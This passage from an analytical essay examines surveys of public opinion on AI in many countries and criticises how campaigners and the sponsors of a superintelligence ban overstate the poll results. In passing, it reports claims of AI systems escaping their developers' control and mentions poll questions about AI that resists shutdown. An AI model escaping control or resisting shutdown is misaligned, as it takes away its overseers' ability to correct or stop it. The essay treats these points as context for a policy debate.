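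The next table shows how many people in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The last column is from a separate survey Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025, which asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. A dash marks countries that weren't in the Google survey.

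| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI | Put AI advances before regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 53% |
| Indonesia | 76% | – |
| Malaysia | 73% | – |
| Thailand | 70% | – |
| India | 65% | 46% |
| Poland | 61% | 67% |
| Germany | 49% | 63% |
| France | 42% | 65% |
| Canada | 40% | 52% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 54% |
| Hungary | 33% | – |
| Japan | 32% | 67% |
| United States | 31% | 53% |

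The regions are less uniform than summaries of these surveys imply. Japanese respondents trusted their government about as little as Americans did, and trust among Poles was nearly twice that among Hungarians. Trust in government also doesn't consistently match a preference for either advances or regulation. Japan combines low trust with a strong preference for advances, while India combines fairly high trust with a slight preference for regulation. Because "regulation" in Google's question meant protecting industries, people who chose advances weren't rejecting safety rules.

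Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries had gloomier results than Ipsos's. New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 16% were more excited than concerned. Pew also offered the answer "equally concerned and excited", which a median of 42% chose. The mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can think AI is useful on balance and still feel uneasy about it.

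### Why optimism about AI products isn't acceptance of succession

An Indonesian who agrees that AI products do more good than harm may be thinking of a translation app. Such products serve people, and the question is based on the assumption that people will keep deciding whether to use them. Over 80% of respondents in the four Southeast Asian countries expected AI to profoundly change their lives, but this doesn't show that they would welcome every possible change.

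*UK Compass* offers some evidence that enthusiasm for AI and a desire to restrain it are only loosely related. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely than white British respondents to be excited about AI (30% compared with 17%), but large majorities of both groups supported strong regulation (79% and 86%, respectively).

Trust in government is also a poor substitute. A Singaporean who trusts the authorities to regulate AI may be relying on them to keep humans in charge, while someone who distrusts their government may therefore prefer to be ruled by a machine. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in many countries, trust in the country's ability to regulate AI was related to party affiliation or support for the governing coalition, so the figures partly measure the popularity of whoever is in office.

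None of these international results comes from a question about succession, so they can't be used to rank countries by their acceptance of it. That ranking might even be the reverse of the one for optimism. People in a very religious country, for example, could be delighted with AI tools but appalled at the idea of machine successors.

### Why countries are hard to compare

The order of countries can depend on the survey, even for a simple question. In spring 2025, Ipsos found more trust in AI regulation in Indonesia (76%) than in India (65%). Pew found more in India (89%) than in Indonesia (74%). Stanford HAI describes Americans as having the lowest trust of any country surveyed, which is true of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey. But that survey didn't include Greece, where Pew found that 22% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. The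 wording may explain some of the discrepancies, since Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" and Pew about regulating it effectively.

Sampling is another likely cause. People who answer surveys online tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots, especially in poorer countries. In the online Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India said they regularly used AI at work. In Pew's survey, only 14% of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI. Employees aren't typical of all adults, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the two surveys reached very different people. Differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remain after controlling for age and education. This partly addresses the problem, but people of the same age and education can still differ in how much time they spend online. In Poland, Pew found that 68% of near-constant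 internet users had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of less frequent users.

Some surveys also use different recruitment methods in different countries. For the Google survey, Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) lists online panels and river sampling (inviting people while they browse other websites) in 20 countries. In the United States, Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random. Any difference between Americans and others in that survey could therefore be partly due to how participants were recruited.

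People in different countries also have different habits when they answer. Suppose acquiescence adds *k*₁ points to agreement in one country and *k*₂ in another. Then

observed gap = true gap + (*k*₁ − *k*₂)

and a country can appear more optimistic simply because its people agree more readily. The Ipsos results on feelings pass a rough test for this. Acquiescence should raise agreement both with "AI makes me excited" and with "AI makes me nervous", but Southeast Asians were more excited than nervous and many Western countries combined low excitement with high nervousness. The divide over feelings is therefore probably real. Trust in government had no opposite statement, so acquiescence could account for some of the 49-point gap between Singapore and Japan. Willingness to give an opinion varies too. When Ipsos asked for Google how excited people were about AI companions, 18% of Japanese respondents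 said they didn't know, almost twice the average.

Translation would be a particular problem for polls on superintelligence. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used 36 languages in 21 countries. "Superintelligence" is unfamiliar even to many English speakers, and a translator might choose a word that suggests brilliance or one that suggests something beyond human control. Pollsters could reduce the problem by describing what the system can do and having a second translator turn the description back into English. They would also need to check what respondents pictured, because even an accurate translation can remind people of different films.

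In some countries, people may not feel free to criticise the government, so their answers about trust in regulators may reflect caution as well as trust. A question about banning superintelligence could be just as sensitive where the government has made AI a national goal. China appears in Stanford HAI's Ipsos charts on excitement and jobs but not in the one on trust in government. Researchers can protect respondents with a list experiment, in which everyone sees a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with, but half the sample's list includes an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two halves' averages estimates support for that statement without revealing anyone's answer. This method needs a much larger sample than a direct question.

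### Whether the world wants a ban

The known polls on banning superintelligence or smarter-than-human AI are from the United States and Britain, which together have about 5% of the world's population. If 60% of people in both countries supported a ban, worldwide support could be from 3% to 98%, depending on what the other 95% think. There may be other polls, especially in languages other than English. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, lists 78 questions from 24 countries on personal use of AI, but only five on banning superintelligence, all from one organisation in one country. The database is incomplete, since both American and British pollsters had asked about such bans by 2023.

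Majorities outside the United States might well support a ban if pollsters asked about one. Pew found no country where most people were mainly excited about AI, and support for caution tends to be high when pollsters offer it without mentioning a downside. In all 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed, most people thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI. But a disclosure rule is much milder than a ban, and Americans prefer safety standards to a ban, which is a reason to doubt that a ban would be the first choice elsewhere. People in Southeast Asia, where trust in regulators is high, might see even less need for one.

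## How advocates use the numbers in policy arguments

Campaigners describe what humanity thinks of superintelligence, though most of the world's people have never answered a poll on it. They cite surveys to argue that a law would be popular, that AI companies lack permission for what they are doing, or that people who would welcome AI successors disagree with everyone else. These claims often go further than the survey questions support.

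### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text. The institute's website dates this page to March 2026.

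Campaigners normally cite polls as a reason to pass a law, but under the Statement's buy-in condition the public would also help decide when the law ends. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could keep it prohibited for any reason, including a dislike of being succeeded by machines. If the public came to accept AI succession, it could help lift the prohibition, so the Statement doesn't guarantee that humans will stay in charge forever.

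The signatories didn't define "strong", name anyone to judge it, or specify which country's public counts. These omissions could matter a great deal, because meeting the safety condition would also do much to meet the buy-in condition. In the institute's autumn 2025 survey, about 34% of American adults would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and another 16% were already content for development to go ahead. If they all trusted the scientists, support would reach about 50%, or 66% if the 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous also came to support it. The 30% who wanted superhuman AI never to exist would presumably still object, and governments could disagree about whether the remaining support was strong enough.

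The institute released the survey alongside the Statement, and the press release overstates the results in several places. It gives 64% as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement on safety, a misreading that the institute's web summary makes easy. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the people who said "never" separately. The article also disclosed that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

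Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", even people content with normal business processes, the ambiguous group and those who gave no opinion.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that companies were racing towards AI "designed to replace people" and that none of them had asked humanity whether this was OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. It did not ask them about AI designed to replace people, and two-thirds said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

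The Future of Life Institute's own summary of the survey draws a milder conclusion, describing the results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously and responsibly". The two documents don't contradict each other, since one could want cautious progress on most AI and a prohibition on superintelligence, but they use the same survey to support different policies.

In February 2026 the institute tested a principle very close to the Statement, and 69% of likely voters agreed with it. That is much better evidence of support for the Statement than anything in the original press release. But the question combined the two conditions, so a voter who would leave the decision to scientists could not reject only the public's veto. It also asked members of the public whether the public should have a say, which few are likely to oppose.

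### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The February poll accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles published in March 2026. Its fieldwork began ten days after the institute announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The declaration's endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI.

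On the Declaration's website, the Future of Life Institute reports the broadest pair of statements under the heading "Voters reject the 'race to replace' approach to AI". Neither statement contains the word "race", and only the one that 80% of voters chose contains "replace". The phrase is the campaigners' description of what the companies are doing. Voters who shared that opinion might have recognised it in the rejected statement's call for fast progress, but other voters had no reason to.

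The highlights on the same page describe the 80% far more accurately, as support for keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, clear limits and corporate accountability. That support would have been enough to back most of the Declaration's demands, on matters such as liability, monopolies and the protection of children. The claim about replacement makes the argument more dramatic but does little to support these demands.

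Another sentence on the page, right after a reference to the earlier polling on superhuman AI, describes the public as unpersuaded by "industry claims that such systems are inevitable". This conflicts with the institute's own autumn 2025 survey, in which 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Expecting something is weaker than thinking it inevitable, but most respondents evidently found the industry's forecast believable.

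### Public Citizen's memo

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that also endorsed the Declaration, collected existing polls instead of commissioning a new one. Its April memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), begins by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition". It then lists about two dozen results, the oldest from December 2021, on subjects as varied as deepfakes, chatbots for children, state laws and self-driving buses.

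Most of the results show support for regulation. Apart from support for bans on particular uses, such as deceptive deepfakes of political candidates, the evidence of support for prohibition comes from the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey. The memo quotes the survey's figures for expert-level AI but leaves out the higher ones for superhuman AI. None of the listed polls included a question about AI succession.

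The claim that most people support "regulation or prohibition" is true if most people support regulation, even if hardly anyone wants to prohibit anything. The institute used the same construction in the title of its 2025 survey summary, with "or Prohibition" in brackets.

The claim that voters oppose AI's development is weaker still. In an Ipsos poll on the list, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advances. Some of the memo's headings also go beyond what the polls asked. According to one, Americans reject the idea that competition with China justifies "leaving AI unregulated". Respondents had chosen between a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters preferred the careful approach, but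 the mention of terrorists must have increased that share.

The memo warns lawmakers that anyone aligned with the AI industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". The warning has force only if voters act on their opinions. The memo cites a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. But Gold reported that when Alex Bores's organisation asked voters in September 2026 which issues they cared about, AI came last of 13. Bores favours regulation, so his organisation had no obvious reason to want that result. A politician could therefore disagree with most voters about AI and lose very few votes.

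### The sponsors of the ban

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act made little use of polls when they launched it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited none. The case for the bill relied on recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, and on earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology became too dangerous. When Sanders and Casar presented the bill later that month, they also had endorsements from people in the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a supporter at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind.

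Sanders does appeal to public consent in the announcement, though, saying that a handful of technology oligarchs should not decide humanity's future and that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future". Data for Progress published its poll on the plan about a week later. Common Dreams reported support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, although Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

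Sanders has cited polls to argue for AI regulation in general. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, he used Quinnipiac's findings that 55% of Americans think AI will do more harm than good and 74% think the government isn't doing enough to regulate it. He added that only 5% think the people leading AI development represent their interests. The 5% figure is accurate, but he omitted the 46% who told Quinnipiac they didn't know enough to say. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, he has also cited a poll in which 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. That 97% must include many people who would oppose his bill.

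The bill is also broader than the bans pollsters have asked about. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Common Dreams, voters were asked about a ban on AI that could *surpass* human cognition and resist shutdown. A system that only matches humans, which the bill would permanently ban, is much closer to what the Future of Life Institute called expert-level AI. Only 17% of adults thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. Support might fall if voters heard the full definition or learned of the penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

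### The AI Frontiers essay

AI Frontiers' September 2026 essay *Suicidal Compassion* uses public opinion to argue against total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever one produces the most wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it. If AI minds could be far happier and more numerous than humans, this view might favour giving them nearly everything, or even replacing humans with them. The essay contends that utilitarians hold influential positions in AI companies, and that it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let AI development follow a worldview that "the vast majority of the public rejects".

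The essay cites no survey of the public to support this. Its only numbers on opinion come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. If he is right, about 85% hold neither view.

The claim about the public may well be true, but it combines two claims, that people reject utilitarianism and that they reject being replaced. A person can put their own children before strangers, which utilitarians in principle should not do, and still accept a peaceful succession. The essay also describes successionists who aren't utilitarians and who value intelligence instead of happiness. The experiments on extinction make it likely that most people would reject replacement, but they are much weaker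 evidence about what people think of utilitarianism. The public accepts at least part of the utilitarian case for AI minds, since 71% of the AIMS respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect.

Opinion could also depend on which version of the future people heard about. The essay discusses a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which describes a compromise that would give 99.99% of resources to AI minds and 0.01% to humans. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium. But 0.01% of the resources of many galaxies would be far more than humanity has now, and a pollster who mentioned that might get a different answer from one who mentioned the terrarium.

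### From public rejection to policy

Campaigners rarely state the whole argument, but Aguirre, Sanders and the AI Frontiers essay all rely on parts of it. The table lists its steps in order.

| Step | What polls can contribute | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public rejects AI succession | Indirect evidence, from questions about control and extinction | A poll that asks about succession |
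| Developers are seeking succession, or risking it | Only what people believe about developers | Developers' own statements, tests of AI systems, expert forecasts |
| A decision this large requires public consent | Evidence that people want a say | A moral argument |
| Development should therefore stop or wait | Evidence of which remedies people prefer | Reasons to expect the remedy to work |

Campaigners could strengthen their argument by starting with a weaker claim. If AI succession requires the public's consent, they only have to point out that nobody has obtained it, not prove that the public has refused. Anyone who wants to go ahead would then have to produce a poll, or better still a vote, showing that the public agrees.

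The step about developers depends on whether they are trying to replace humanity with AI or merely risking it. By Critch's estimates, only a minority in the industry would welcome replacement. The evidence of risk is stronger and comes largely from insiders. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Polls can't confirm or refute a forecast like that. In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 survey, 61% of voters believed that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, but most of them have no special knowledge of the subject.

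Polls do show that people want AI companies to have less power over the decision. The poll for Bores's organisation found that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley", in Gold's words. The public is an easy choice over billionaires. In the Future of Life Institute poll, voters preferred a statement that the public should guide "big decisions about AI's role in society" to the alternative by 69% to 16%. But this statement also opposed monopolies, while the alternative defended large companies and didn't mention who should decide.

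Other results suggest that many people would prefer to leave the decision to experts. When Bryson Gillette asked in autumn 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies building AI came fourth, though they came first among respondents who knew least about it. Americans seem more certain that the companies shouldn't decide alone than that the public should decide.

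Even if everyone wanted a say in whether AI replaces humanity, that wouldn't prove that their consent is necessary. Inventors didn't ask the public before introducing the car or the internet, and few people think they should have held a vote. Advocates who say AI succession requires public consent have to explain why it is different. The obvious answer is that it would affect everyone and might be impossible to reverse. But in that case the consent of Americans isn't enough, because people in other countries and future generations would be affected too, and pollsters can't ask future generations.

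Advocates also need to explain why stopping is better than other remedies, because people who haven't consented to a danger might be satisfied with rules that remove it.

### Standards or a ban

The AI Policy Institute disagrees with those who read the polls as a call for prohibition. It concludes from its June 2026 poll that most voters want safe deployment of AI, not a ban or a free-for-all. The institute also opposes the industry's case against regulation. It says its purpose is to educate people about the need for public oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". Mark Beall, of its sister organisation the AI Policy Network, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

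Supporters of the Statement can reply that the poll tested a much broader ban than theirs, which covers only superintelligence. The standards that voters preferred also included keeping AI under human control. If nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence, enforcing the standards would have much the same effect as prohibiting it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, similarly describes it in the press release as not really a ban but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

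This is a good defence of the Statement, although the condition about buy-in goes beyond safety. It doesn't work for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would keep superintelligence illegal even if developers proved it safe. A senator who wanted to follow the polls closely would have more reason to support strict standards, or a conditional ban on superintelligence alone, than a permanent ban.

### Who pays for the polls and who words them

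Opponents of a ban can object that campaign groups pay for polls and choose the wording. On regulation, campaigners can reasonably answer that pollsters with no stake in the result find similar majorities. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to a spring survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The question offered all three answers and was about as neutral as such a question can be. In September, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. When Rethink Priorities made the wording of the 2023 pause question more neutral, supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

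No independent pollster seems to have tested the more dramatic claims by repeating the Future of Life Institute's questions about replacement or by asking whether prohibition should last until the public agrees to lift it. Mousicos reported a 2026 survey in which 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but it is only a partial check because Bryson Gillette conducted both that survey and the institute's 2025 survey.

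Industry polls have the same weakness. A lobbyist could cite the survey Ipsos ran for Google as evidence that most Americans oppose regulation, but the question was about protecting industries, not safety. Its wording favoured progress, much as the Future of Life Institute's broadest pair of statements favoured caution. A lobbyist could also use TechNet's finding that 69% of voters worried about other countries moving faster on AI to argue against a ban, but respondents didn't have to choose between speed and safety.

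There is no known industry-funded poll on banning superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, instead warns in its response (ITIF, 2026) of lost benefits, including medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. ITIF does conduct polls, though, and Public Citizen's memo cites one from February 2026 in which 79% of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Because an opponent of the ban conducted that poll, campaign groups can't have produced the result by slanting the question.

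### Whether a majority can be wrong

A successionist could accept every poll result and still object that popularity doesn't determine what is valuable. Majorities have been badly wrong before about whose interests count, and AI minds, if they can feel anything, have no vote. The AI Frontiers essay quotes a related argument by the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who thinks humans should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely to answer important moral questions correctly.

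This is a strong objection to anyone who reasons that AI succession must be bad because most people dislike it. Polls are poor evidence of whether it would be bad, especially when respondents have barely thought about it. But the argument from consent doesn't depend on the majority being right. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help must still not perform it on a competent adult who refuses. Similarly, someone who believes that AI successors would make the universe better may try to persuade people, but isn't entitled to impose those successors on them.

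The successionist can reply that a patient who refuses surgery mainly affects their own life, while humanity would also be deciding for AI minds that might have flourished. How much this matters depends on whether beings that don't yet exist can have a claim to be created, which philosophers dispute. Most people don't think a couple wrongs the children they decide not to have. The reply is stronger once sentient AIs exist, because keeping them under human control could harm them. Even then, it would be a better argument for treating them well, and perhaps giving them a share of power, than for replacing humans.

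Campaigners who appeal to public consent also have to accept that the public could one day give it. The Statement's signatories have accepted this, at least on paper, by making public buy-in one of their conditions. The Sanders–Casar bill has no such condition, so if the public came to want superintelligence, it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.
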